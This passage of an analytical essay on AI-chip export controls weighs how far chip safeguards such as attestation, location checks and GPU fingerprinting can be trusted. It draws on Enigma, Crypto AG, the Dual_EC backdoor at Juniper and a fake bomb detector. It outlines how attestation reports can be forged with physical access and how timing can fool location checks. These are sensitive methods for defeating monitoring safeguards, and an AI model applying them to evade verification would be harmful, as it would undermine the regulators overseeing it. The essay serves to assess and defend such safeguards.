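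But Iraqi forces relied on the device. In November 2009, Bend Bulletin's *Iraqis’ bomb detectors seen as all but useless* reported that hundreds of checkpoints used it, normally instead of physically inspecting vehicles. According to Arab News' *Worthless ‘bomb detectors’ putting Iraqi lives at risk*, if the antenna pointed at a car, guards usually sent it to a second area, where they asked for identification and perhaps looked in the boot. They let other cars drive on. The device therefore directed the guards' limited attention at random.

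The number of people who died as a result is harder to establish. On 25 October 2009, bombers got almost two tonnes of explosives into central Baghdad and killed 153 people, according to DefenceTalk's *Iraq explosives detection gadget does not work*. At McCormick's trial, prosecutors said that truck bombers had driven through checkpoints that used the device before hitting the justice and foreign ministries. The defence replied that the checkpoints had other detectors, and that nobody had proved that the ADE 651 had missed a particular bomb. Hone accepted that the evidence could not tie the device to any specific death, but found that the fraud had "in all probability" contributed to deaths and injuries. He sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison, the maximum.

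The Interior Ministry's inspector general went further, telling American officials that many lives had been lost, according to SIGIR (2010), the US inspector general's office. He also told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Arab News, that the device and other security measures together had prevented only 19% of bombings in one area. That is a poor record, but we cannot tell from it how much of the result was due to the device rather than everything else at the checkpoints, or how many bombs guards would have found without it.

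The device stayed in use even after its flaws were publicly known. Britain banned its export to Iraq and Afghanistan in January 2010, but an Iraqi government inquiry then declared that more than half of the devices were good. By that year, many police officers had stopped believing in them. In The Independent's *Iraq bomb deaths blamed on 'useless' detectors*, one captain said his men had been happy to receive the devices in early 2009 but were now embarrassed by them. But these doubts did not necessarily change what happened at checkpoints. A false reading held up The Independent's reporter for 45 minutes that week. Officials who had taken bribes also had a reason to keep defending the purchase. In such cases, the relying party can go on acting as if a safeguard works long after the evidence against it is public.

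### Partial breaks and the alternative to a safeguard

The ADE 651 stopped people only by chance, but a broken chip safeguard might still stop some smugglers. A break may work only on certain chip models or take hours of skilled work on each chip. If it worked on a quarter of the chips and the losses rose in proportion, L2 would be 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 35. That is less than the loss of 40 with no safeguard, so BIS would be better off with the safeguard even if it were certain to be partly broken. This calculation understates the loss if smugglers seek out the chips they know how to break.

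Deceiving the relying party can also be expensive. The cost of the dummy servers and workers in the alleged Supermicro scheme, for example, might have deterred a smaller group. Cost is not always as strong a deterrent against breaking a safeguard digitally, because a method that is expensive to develop may be cheap to reuse on thousands of chips.

The comparison also depends on what the relying party would do without the safeguard. Careful inspection does not always take its place, as Iraq's mixed experience shows. Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi finally banned the detectors after a minibus bomb killed almost 300 people in Baghdad on 3 July 2016. Hendawi reports that the bus would have passed at least half a dozen checkpoints, most of which probably used the device. After the ban, soldiers mostly waved drivers through, occasionally checking their papers and glancing inside the car. Police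 dogs were slow and added to the traffic.

However, Iraq also had nearly 70 vehicles with real explosives scanners, imported the year before and left in Interior Ministry garages. A political dispute over who should control Baghdad's security may have kept them there. Guards at many checkpoints became no more careful after the bombing, but the ministry's spokesman said that scanner vehicles were now at checkpoints on the main roads into the capital.

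L0, the loss without a safeguard, depends on which of these outcomes occurs. If BIS would do little more than skim the paperwork in the absence of a chip safeguard, L0 might be 70 instead of 40, and the break-even chance of a secret break would rise from 40% to 70%. If BIS would carry out frequent, competent inspections, L0 might be only 20, and the break-even chance would fall to 20%.

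## How secure the safeguards in today's AI chips are

The break-even calculations need a value for q, the chance that somebody has secretly broken a safeguard. Nobody can measure q directly, because the public record contains only disclosed breaks. But it also shows how often researchers have broken similar security features, what it cost them and how long the flaws had gone unnoticed. On that evidence, an owner with a good laboratory could probably forge reports from many of the machines now in use. It is much less clear whether any smuggler or government has done so.

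### The record of similar hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* collects reasons to doubt the security features in AI chips. Researchers working alone on small budgets have defeated the hardware security of leading companies several times. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high-level certification. Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA have all had failures in secure boot, which should stop a device from running unapproved firmware. In 2024 alone, Intel counted 55 newly discovered vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's roots of trust and confidential computing. (Confidential computing encrypts and isolates a customer's work so that even the machine's operator cannot read it, and uses attestation to prove that the protection is on.)

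The count of 55 is hard to interpret without knowing who has looked for flaws, since a product that nobody examines has no known vulnerabilities. Hardware security academics consulted for the paper said that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. NVIDIA had no bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, and companies that had one rarely offered more than $100,000 for even a critical hardware flaw. By comparison, 10,000 H100s diverted using such a flaw would be worth $300 million at the paper's price of $30,000 each.

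Intel has let at least one outside company, Google, review its confidential computing code. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) describes a five-month review in 2025 in which Google, partly with AI tools, found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses and possible improvements. Intel has patched all five vulnerabilities. The review was incomplete because Google could not get the source code for one component and left out one known type of attack.

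NVIDIA's system is harder for outsiders to examine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied confidential computing on the H100 and found little public documentation, mostly closed code and a complicated design layered over older components. They had to infer what some parts of the chip did from how NVIDIA's software communicated with them. They also describe a small processor in the H100 that NVIDIA designed for confidential computing. Only this processor appears to have access to the chip's identity key. This finding weakens the criticism in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that leading AI chips have no region devoted solely to security.

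Stronger security can also reduce speed. In one mode for linking several GPUs, NVIDIA removed the encryption between them "to improve performance". *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, confirms that these links are unencrypted on Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but says that Blackwell encrypts them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack at nearly full speed for the newest generation, Vera Rubin. The trade-off has therefore shrunk with each generation, although the older chips remain in use.

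Flaws in the silicon last as long as the chip does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, so a government that discovered such a flaw would probably have to keep using the flawed chips. A software update can sometimes mitigate the problem. AMD, for example, issued an update for a flaw in code that it cannot rewrite after manufacture, and attestation can confirm that the update is installed.

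Some products have become much harder to break. In the early to mid-2010s, people often "jailbroke" iPhones by bypassing secure boot. Publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners have not updated the operating system for several years, though unpublished methods may work on newer versions. The paper acknowledges that existing features in AI chips may be secure enough, but it predicts that without a major effort, on-chip safeguards will have design flaws that nobody can repair. Much of its evidence comes from phones, personal computers and server processors, so that evidence supports a general suspicion of AI chips better than it supports any particular value of q.

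### A valid report from a fully updated machine

In October 2025, academics showed that someone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could forge attestations from current Intel and AMD machines. SecurityWeek reported that they also defeated attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing, which depends on Intel and AMD processors.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum essay whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged attestation report that passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". A rule requiring the latest firmware, which regulators would naturally adopt after news of a flaw, would have accepted the forgery and rejected honest machines that were behind on updates. A list of approved fingerprints would not help either, because an operator who can forge a report can fill in whatever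 the list requires. According to the essay, no update can remove the weakness from machines already sold.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research "does not change" Intel's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, meaning that the product does not promise to stop them. Intel (2025) had taken the same view of two related attacks and did not plan to list them in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so an agency that watched only the catalogue would have missed them. Intel did advise anyone relying on such machines to understand how well the machines are physically protected. AMD did not plan a fix either, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no evidence that anyone had used the new attack outside research.

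NVIDIA promises somewhat more than Intel and AMD do. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among the threats that NVIDIA's confidential computing should resist, but exclude "sophisticated" ones. But the system needs an Intel or AMD processor alongside the GPU, and NVIDIA cannot promise that the processor will resist basic physical attacks when Intel and AMD have declined to. A regulator who read only NVIDIA's white paper could easily miss this. Vendors may also have commercial reasons to describe their products generously.

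The security technologist Bruce Schneier criticizes vendors for excluding physical attacks from the protection they offer. His *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls physical access "exactly the threat model" that such hardware should withstand. The vendors can reply that they published this limit in advance, but an export agency still needs protection against physical attacks.

The researchers traced the failure of GPU attestation to the processor next to the GPU, so the result does not show that an attacker can copy the identity key inside an NVIDIA GPU. Ping-based location verification could use that key instead. Copying it would probably take more specialised equipment than the researchers used, but a state or a large smuggling ring could afford that equipment.

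Vendors fix some flaws, including a few they had not promised to fix. Researchers at ETH Zurich found one that let a malicious host forge AMD attestation reports without physical access to the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixed firmware dated from late November 2025 onwards and the minimum versions a verifier can require. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers a separate flaw that required physical access. AMD considered this flaw out of scope but fixed it in December 2025.

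### Who holds the machine

A cloud customer can often accept a product that does not stop physical attacks, because the likely attackers are other customers or a dishonest administrator working over the network. At a large cloud company, a physical attacker would have to get equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, attach it to a live server and retrieve the results. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that several people would probably know about the attack, and any of them could report it.

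Someone trying to defeat an export agency's chip safeguards may own the building where the chips are kept and employ its guards. They can also buy spare servers to practise on and replace any they ruin. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers physically extracting keys "relatively low-hanging fruit" under an international treaty, where the audited state holds the chips. If that state also controlled a chip company's certifying key, it could produce valid reports without having the chip.

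The same $1,000 attack therefore means a low q for a bank that rents GPUs from a large cloud company and a much higher one for BIS when it monitors an unfamiliar firm in Malaysia. BIS could lower q without changing the chip by favouring data centres whose operators have a lot to lose and let outsiders control physical access.

A report from a server in somebody's basement can look just like one from a guarded data centre. Intel's newest remedy is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard dated 23 July 2026, defines the statement. If a cloud company signed one for each of its servers, a customer could reject reports from any other server.

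The owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager, signs these statements rather than Intel, so they are little use to an agency that suspects the owner. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, Company-1 could have signed truthful statements for thousands of servers before shipping the servers to China. Bronk and colleagues recommend that such statements expire quickly, but Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default.

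### What certification can miss

GPUs are large, complicated chips whose makers care most about speed. Secure elements are small chips that do little except guard keys, and their makers expect attackers to get hold of them. These smaller chips should be about the best commercial hardware security can offer. The German company Infineon is one of their largest producers.

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab disclosed a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library. An attacker with physical access to a device could copy its secret signing key and make a working clone. According to NinjaLab, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. It affected the YubiKey 5, a popular security key for logging in to websites, and Infineon chips that computers use as a root of trust.

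The 80 evaluations that missed the flaw were most likely not independent, because the products shared a library and evaluators who work from similar checklists tend to overlook the same things. If the evaluations had been independent, each with a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been 0.9 to the power of 80, or about 1 in 4,600. Since they probably were not, the eightieth certificate probably added very little assurance to the first. A regulator who relied on the number of certificates behind an AI chip could overestimate its security in the same way.

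Infineon had a similar case before. In October 2017, bit-tech (2017) reported a flaw in Infineon chips made since at least 2012, which attackers could exploit without having the device. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that Germany's federal cybersecurity office issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with updated software after the 2024 disclosure. Certificates can thus be a reliable record of a repair even when the original certification missed the fault.

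NinjaLab advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because an affected key was still safer than none. Most password thieves work remotely, and copying a key required physical access, expensive equipment and technical skill. For a compromised chip safeguard, the right advice might well be to stop relying on it, because a smuggler has physical access to the chip.

### Identifying a GPU without a stored key

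*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising each GPU by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, so that there is no stored key for an attacker to copy. An earlier paper on online tracking, *DRAWNAPART* (2022), used such differences to tell apart web users' devices and warned of the threat to privacy.

Before a GPU is sold, someone runs a test program on it with many random inputs, or seeds, and records the results. Later, a landmark server sends the GPU one of these seeds, times the reply and checks it against the recorded result. Each seed is used only once, like the challenge in attestation.

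Tee and Happel tested 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs that they rented through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and the other two as later checks. The closest match in the record to a single run came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). With the better of two runs, the match was right every time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

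These are good results for a small test, but the closest match is always one of the 24 GPUs on record, so the test does not measure how often an unregistered substitute would pass, which is what BIS would need to know. Across the 100,000 GPUs in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a 1.2% error rate would give 1,200 wrong answers in every round of single-run checks. Tee and Happel expect that a larger fleet would need more measurements per GPU to stay accurate.

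Timing is a harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a signal at the speed of light needs only 12 milliseconds to get from Kuala Lumpur to Hainan and back. An operator who made the program finish 0.4% sooner, perhaps by running the chip faster than normal, would save those 12 milliseconds, and the GPU could then answer from Hainan as quickly as if it were in Kuala Lumpur.

The seeds also run out, since a daily check for five years would use up 1,825 of them. Recording eight runs for each of those seeds would keep every GPU on the test program for almost 12 hours before its sale. The records would need strict protection, because anyone who stole them could look up the right answers.

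Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and temperature changes, or that an attacker cannot simulate a GPU well enough to pass the check in its place. They suggest developing many different test programs and keeping some secret, so that an operator who had defeated the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a similar method that needs no vendor key and works on consumer graphics cards. It cautions that motivated people can evade location checks based on network delays, and a fingerprint alone would not prevent that.

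## Trusted cipher equipment that was secretly compromised

The flaw in Infineon's chips went unnoticed for 14 years, but there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it. Cipher equipment has a better-documented history of secret breaks that opponents did exploit. German forces relied on the Enigma machine throughout the Second World War, over a hundred governments bought machines from the Swiss firm Crypto AG, and businesses and government agencies protected their networks with firewalls from the American company Juniper. In all three cases, users kept trusting the equipment for years after an outsider found or created a way to read their messages.

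### Enigma and its enormous number of keys

Enigma was a portable electrical machine with a keyboard and 26 lamps. When an operator pressed a letter, a current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, then through three wired wheels called rotors. A reflector sent it back through the rotors by a different route, and a lamp showed the enciphered letter. The right-hand rotor turned with every keystroke, so pressing the same letter twice usually lit different lamps. A receiver whose machine had the same settings, known as the key, could type in the enciphered text and read the original. The key changed at least daily.

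A. Ray Miller, writing for the US National Security Agency (NSA), calculated how many keys a codebreaker typically faced:

150,738,274,937,250 × 60 × 17,576 × 676 ≈ 1.07 × 10²³

The first number is how many ways ten plugboard cables can be connected, and the second is how many ways three rotors can be chosen from five and ordered. The third is how many starting positions the rotors have, and the last is how many positions are possible for the notches that made one rotor turn the next. After a similar analysis, one German cryptographer judged the cipher "virtually incapable of solution" if its users distributed the keys correctly.

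But the number of keys measures only the work of trying them all. A simple substitution cipher, in which each letter always stands for the same other letter, has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, keys, about 3,750 times as many as Enigma had. Yet people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles by looking for common letters. In *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure and Why They Were Wrong*, the historian R. A. Ratcliff (2003) says the Germans' mistake was to neglect "the practical mathematics of cipher machines". Most of Enigma's keys came from the plugboard, and codebreakers found ways to test the rotors without trying every plugboard connection. That left 60 × 17,576, or about a million, combinations of rotor order and position, which a machine could search.

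Polish codebreakers were the first to break Enigma, in the 1930s. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, they worked out the rotor wiring from intercepted messages and a few documents from a spy. They then built replicas of the machine, as well as "Bombes", which checked possible settings much faster than people could. When a German attack seemed near, they gave their methods to Britain and France.

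British codebreakers at Bletchley Park had their own Bombes from 1940. They also used "cribs", or guesses at a message's wording, which were easier to make when German units repeated a whole message in several keys, as they sometimes did. The codebreakers read the German air force's main key almost daily from early 1940 and broke into the German navy's traffic in August 1941. They could not read the Atlantic U-boat cipher from February to December 1942 because a fourth rotor had been added. By 1945 they had broken more than 200 Enigma networks, though many only briefly or irregularly.

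### The inquiries that kept clearing Enigma

The Germans had strong evidence within months of the war's start that the Poles had broken Enigma. Meyer reports in *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified NSA article, that German cryptanalysts found decrypted German messages after Germany conquered Poland in 1939. Captured Poles said they had broken Enigma, but their interrogators learned no details of the method.

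German experts identified a real weakness in how operators sent each message's starting position. They thought an enemy would need a special machine or a long punch-card operation to exploit it, and doubted that the Poles had tried either, but the Poles had built the machine. The Germans changed the procedure in 1940, added plugboard cables and investigated no further. The army officer who held the captured documents refused to show them to Wilhelm Fenner, a senior codebreaker at the armed forces' high command, because of bad feeling between them.

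The navy held its own inquiry in 1941. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had noticed convoys slipping past his patrol lines. Then, in late September, a British submarine surprised two U-boats at a remote refuelling point off the Cape Verde Islands. Dönitz told the naval staff that the cause was either a compromised cipher or treason.

The Naval Submarine League's *U-Boat Crypto Security, October, 1941*, a digest of an article by the historian Timothy Mulligan, describes how the German naval staff examined four suspicious incidents and looked for the most probable source of British knowledge in each. The staff reasoned, for example, that a British submarine might have been scouting likely refuelling points, and that British reports of U-boat positions could have come from sightings or from direction-finding, which locates a transmitter by the bearing of its signals. It also thought the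 crew of a captured U-boat had probably had time to destroy its code books. In its report of 24 October, the staff therefore cleared the cipher. That month, the British were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after transmission, and all 15 Allied convoys evaded the U-boats' patrol lines.

Each explanation was reasonable, but the staff should also have considered the four incidents together. Suppose they had started with a 10% suspicion that the British were reading the cipher. Suppose also that each incident was certain to happen if the British were reading it, and had a 50% chance of happening if they were not. With a secure cipher, four independent incidents would have only a 1 in 16 chance of all happening. The suspicion should therefore have risen to

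0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/16) = 0.64

or 64%, even though no single incident proved much. The real incidents were not fully independent, because good British direction-finding could explain several of them, so the proper figure would be lower. But an investigator who stops at the first innocent explanation each time will never become more suspicious.

Dönitz raised the question again in February 1943, and the staff again cleared the cipher. That August, an agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. Meyer says German military intelligence considered this agent its best in Washington. The navy called the claim "very improbable" in its war diary, though it recorded another check. According to Meyer, the armed forces' high command did not know about this report and the navy apparently did not know about the Polish evidence, so nobody could connect the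 two.

Another crisis came in March 1944, after the Allies sank two German supply ships in the Indian Ocean within about a month. A U-boat commander who saw the second sinking told headquarters that refuelling meetings had presumably been "systematically compromised". *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a US Navy history, counts 48 major U-boat meetings from September 1943 to March 1944, including 21 at which U-boats reported Allied forces.

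The German navy introduced emergency settings based on crew members' names. These would have helped if the Allies had captured a list of keys, but they did not prevent codebreaking. Investigators apparently concluded that direction-finding and analysis of radio traffic could explain the two sinkings. Ratcliff's *Search for Security* criticizes the navy's methods in several such inquiries and its readiness to blame Allied agents and location technology.

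The evidence is mixed on how completely the Germans were fooled. Ratcliff describes a stubborn confidence in Enigma's security that outlasted the war. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of German naval signals intelligence, still argued that if the Allies had broken Enigma, they would never have kept quiet about it. Britain did not officially admit breaking it until 1974.

Meyer puts more weight on captured wartime papers and finds growing suspicion in them. By 1944, a German lieutenant had shown that correctly guessing 50 letters of a message could reveal the key, and the army was studying attacks that used mechanical aids. Many Germans may therefore have suspected a leak but blamed it on traitors or captured keys.

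*German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) finds that some of Germany's best mathematicians worked on ciphers. It attributes the failure to how Germany used them, and describes six cryptologic organisations that mostly did not cooperate.

Confidence in Enigma also delayed improvements to the machine. A ring with adjustable notches was ready for production in February 1943, and Meyer thinks it was one of several changes that could have ended Allied codebreaking. Officials put off the decision to produce it because they still considered Enigma secure, and a factory was only finishing the first 12,000 rings when the war ended. The historian David Kahn credited Enigma intelligence with shortening the war by two years. His estimate is hard to verify because radar and air patrols also helped defeat the U-boats.

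The Allies did better with their own naval cipher. After heavy convoy losses in March 1943, they examined it, correctly concluded that the Germans were reading it, and changed it in June. Investigators could therefore detect a secret break from unexplained losses if they were willing to suspect their cipher.

### Allied cover stories

German investigators kept finding innocent explanations partly because the Allies had supplied them. British reports often attributed decrypted information to "Boniface", an imaginary agent in German command offices. Ratcliff says commanders could use the information only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation, could explain how they knew it. Allied forces also often sent an aircraft to "find" a U-boat before attacking it. The U-boat's crew would then report the aircraft, giving headquarters an ordinary explanation for the attack.

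This deception sometimes failed. In March 1944, an American estimate of U-boat positions, based partly on decrypts, went out in a message that the Germans could read. The estimate located the submarine U-843 so accurately that German headquarters asked its captain when the enemy had seen him. He knew of no Allied sighting, but he had sent a radio message six days before the date of the estimate, so headquarters could not rule out direction-finding. The Allies' real skill at locating transmitters helped hide that they were also reading the messages.

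### Crypto AG

Unlike Enigma's makers, who had tried to build a secure machine, Crypto AG deliberately sold weak ones. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) uses internal CIA and West German intelligence histories to show how the arrangement grew. By 1967, the NSA had designed the inner workings of a new electronic model. In June 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, agreed to buy the company for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the buyers' names, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

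Crypto AG's electronic machines combined each message with a stream of characters that looked random. In the weakened models, this stream repeated often enough for the NSA to find the pattern, which sometimes cut months of codebreaking to seconds. The company sold secure versions to friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest. Its customers, in more than 120 countries, thought they were buying good equipment from a neutral country, and most of its employees thought so too.

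At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. During the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979–81, the NSA's director could answer about 85% of President Jimmy Carter's questions about Iran's reactions, because Iran and its Algerian intermediaries both used the machines. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company and never bought from it, but the CIA learned about both from their contacts with countries that bought its machines.

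Customers had several warnings. Documents released in the 1970s revealed Hagelin's correspondence with an NSA pioneer. In 1982, after losing the Falklands War, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. A company representative who worked with American intelligence told the Argentines that the leak had probably come from an older voice scrambler, and they kept buying the company's machines. In 1986, President Ronald Reagan publicly described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin, revealing that the United States had read them. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines and became worried, but waited six years to act.

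In March 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know the company's machines were rigged. He spent nine months in prison, and the company paid $1 million for his release. Several countries suspended or cancelled contracts after his story became public, but Iran soon resumed buying. Customers who had already trained their staff and built their communications around the machines probably found it hard to switch.

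Bühler's case also led to a Swiss police investigation in 1994 and 1995, which ended without establishing who owned Crypto AG. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had already learned in autumn 1993 that foreign intelligence agencies owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The service kept this from ministers and the committee, and began collecting technical details so that it could read the machines' messages too.

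*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates parts of the committee's findings, says that among Swiss officials, only the intelligence service's successive heads and at most two other employees knew the secret. The service later got the information it needed with American consent. In 2017, the director of its successor learned how his staff could read messages from the weakened machines, but declined a note on further options. The defence minister did not learn of the operation until August 2019, months before the Washington Post and its German and Swiss partners published the story.

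The BND had left in 1993 because it feared exposure, but the CIA bought its share and continued the operation until 2018. By then, many others knew the machines were weakened. France, Germany, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands had been cooperating on codebreaking since 1976 and had shared details of them. GPDel concluded that Switzerland also shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It judged the intelligence cooperation legal, but said it had been wrong not to inform successive defence ministers.

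### Dual_EC and Juniper

Computers need unpredictable numbers to create encryption keys, just as a verifier needs them for its challenges. Dual_EC, a random number generator that the United States standardised in 2006, had a weakness that only someone with a particular secret number could exploit.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy and gives another point on the curve, but finding the number from the two points is practically impossible for well-chosen curves. The generator keeps a secret number, its state s. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of sQ and uses a coordinate of sP as its next state.

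Suppose that whoever chose the points also knows a secret number d for which P = dQ. They can see an output, try the possible values of its missing digits and recover sQ. Multiplying that by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

which reveals the generator's next state. They can then predict every later output, and the keys that a computer makes from them. Nobody else can tell just by looking at P and Q whether anyone knows d.

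Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately put the weakness in the standard. The US standards agency then advised people to stop using Dual_EC.

Juniper had included Dual_EC since 2008 in the software for its NetScreen firewalls, which protected company and government networks and encrypted traffic between offices. After the 2013 reports, Juniper reassured customers that it had chosen its own Q and that a second, conventional generator processed Dual_EC's output before anyone could see it. If both claims were true, the suspected NSA weakness should not have mattered.

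Stephen Checkoway and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) that a programming error had kept the second generator from ever running, so the firewalls exposed unprocessed Dual_EC output. The version that introduced Dual_EC also lengthened a random value that the firewalls sent unencrypted when starting a connection, which gave an eavesdropper enough output to recover Dual_EC's internal state. We cannot tell from the code whether either change was deliberate.

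In 2012, an intruder changed Q, a constant in the Dual_EC random number generator used by Juniper's firewalls. Anyone who knew the secret number matching the new Q could then decrypt recorded traffic without breaking into each firewall. Juniper discovered the unauthorised code in an internal review and announced it on 17 December 2015, more than three years after the change. Its first repair restored the old Q but kept Dual_EC. In January 2016, the company promised to remove Dual_EC.

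The NSA could presumably exploit the weakness in the original standard, but the Juniper intruder could exploit the same design by changing one constant. The intruder's identity is less certain than the technical evidence. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear* (Robertson, 2021) attributed the changed constant to a Chinese hacking group and reported that the Pentagon had pressed Juniper to include Dual_EC. How much traffic the intruder read is not publicly known, and Juniper's customers may never find out, because decrypting a recorded copy of their traffic leaves no trace on their firewalls.

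### How far the cases carry over to AI chips

The users of these ciphers lost secrets, whereas a chip regulator with a secretly broken safeguard no longer knows whether companies are complying. An eavesdropper can benefit just by listening, but a chip smuggler has to move GPUs, find customers and supply electricity, all of which can leave evidence that does not depend on the safeguard. BIS might therefore have a better chance of discovering a break than Juniper's customers did. However, officials could still repeat the German navy's mistake if they explained one restricted GPU in China as stolen stock, another as a resale and a third as a clerical error, without connecting the evidence.

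The three cases show that a break can stay hidden for years, but they are a poor basis for estimating q, the chance of a secret break, because historians pay more attention to spectacular failures than to ciphers that worked.

The Crypto AG case is most relevant to a treaty partner that buys equipment from a rival state. Inspection can help, but may not be enough. GPDel believes Swiss authorities never received Crypto AG's weakened machines, and credits their ability to inspect the equipment and influence its design. But the Swiss government did buy insecure equipment from another Swiss company, which the Swiss broadcaster SRF identified as Omnisec. Officials didn't find the problem until sometime between 2002 and 2008.

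China has raised the same concern about NVIDIA. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. In a post the following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building in backdoors or kill switches would help hackers.

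The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA's denial could not settle the question either, because a company would probably deny having built one either way. Reber's warning fits what happened at Juniper, although the danger depends on the feature. An intruder who took over a kill switch could stop a data centre, while one who took over a simple location check could learn where the chips were or report a false location. The Chinese buyer would worry more about the kill switch, but a false location report could be enough to hide smuggling from BIS.

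## Why states conceal the breaks they find

A false location report hides smuggling only while BIS believes it, so a break loses most of its value to its holder once BIS learns of it. The holder therefore has a reason to keep the break secret and to avoid using it in ways that attract attention.

### What a secret break is worth

Suppose a break is worth 10 a year to the state that holds it, and the relying party has a 20% chance of discovering it each year. The state gets 10 this year and has an 80% chance of still holding the break next year. If V is the total value of keeping it secret, then

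V = 10 + 0.8V

which gives V = 10 / 0.2 = 50. The state will disclose the break only if disclosure is worth more than 50 to it.

The chance of discovery depends partly on how much the state uses the break. The invented figures below show why a state can benefit from using it sparingly.

| Use of the break | Gain per year | Yearly chance of discovery | Value if kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 20 | 50% | 40 |
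| Moderate | 10 | 20% | 50 |
| Rare | 3 | 10% | 30 |

Sometimes a state does better to leave a break unused for years. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled a government that has a secret way into a rival's computers. Each year it sees how much is at stake, and it uses the secret only if the stakes reach a threshold that it has chosen. The value of the secret is

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

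Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G is the average gain when they do. P is the chance that the secret survives a year of disuse, S is the chance that it survives a year of use, and w is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now. For a state that uses its break every year and doesn't discount the future, p and w are both 1. The formula then reduces to G / (1 − S), which is 50 in the first example.

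Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the choice with a die that sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6. Suppose the secret always survives disuse, has a 50% chance of surviving use, and the discount factor w is 0.9. Using it every year is then worth 6.4, while using it only when the stakes are 4 or higher is worth 7.7. The advantage of waiting grows if a few events matter far more than the rest. With stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same formula gives 19 for using the secret every year and 32 for using it only at the top two stakes.

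Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when little is at stake, because an attacker may be waiting for the stakes to rise. Ten quiet years would not show a treaty partner that no rival held a break. A smuggler has less reason to wait, since a diverted GPU brings in roughly the same profit every year. In their model, constant stakes make it best to use a secret at once and for as long as possible. A state might not wait long either. Training a large AI model takes months, so a state that saved its break for a crisis could start too late.

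### Cheats, spies and honest finders

A state that wants to cheat on a treaty has the most to lose by disclosing a break. Disclosure would remove its cover for future violations and invite questions about past ones. Even if it expected the break to stop working soon, it might prefer to quietly stop using it and hope that nobody investigated earlier violations.

A state that wants to spy needs its rival to keep running valuable work on the flawed chips. It may not have to forge any reports or compromise many chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that stealing a powerful AI model might take only one compromised device, whereas breaking rules on AI development would take a large number. A state can therefore use a break more sparingly for spying than for evading those rules.

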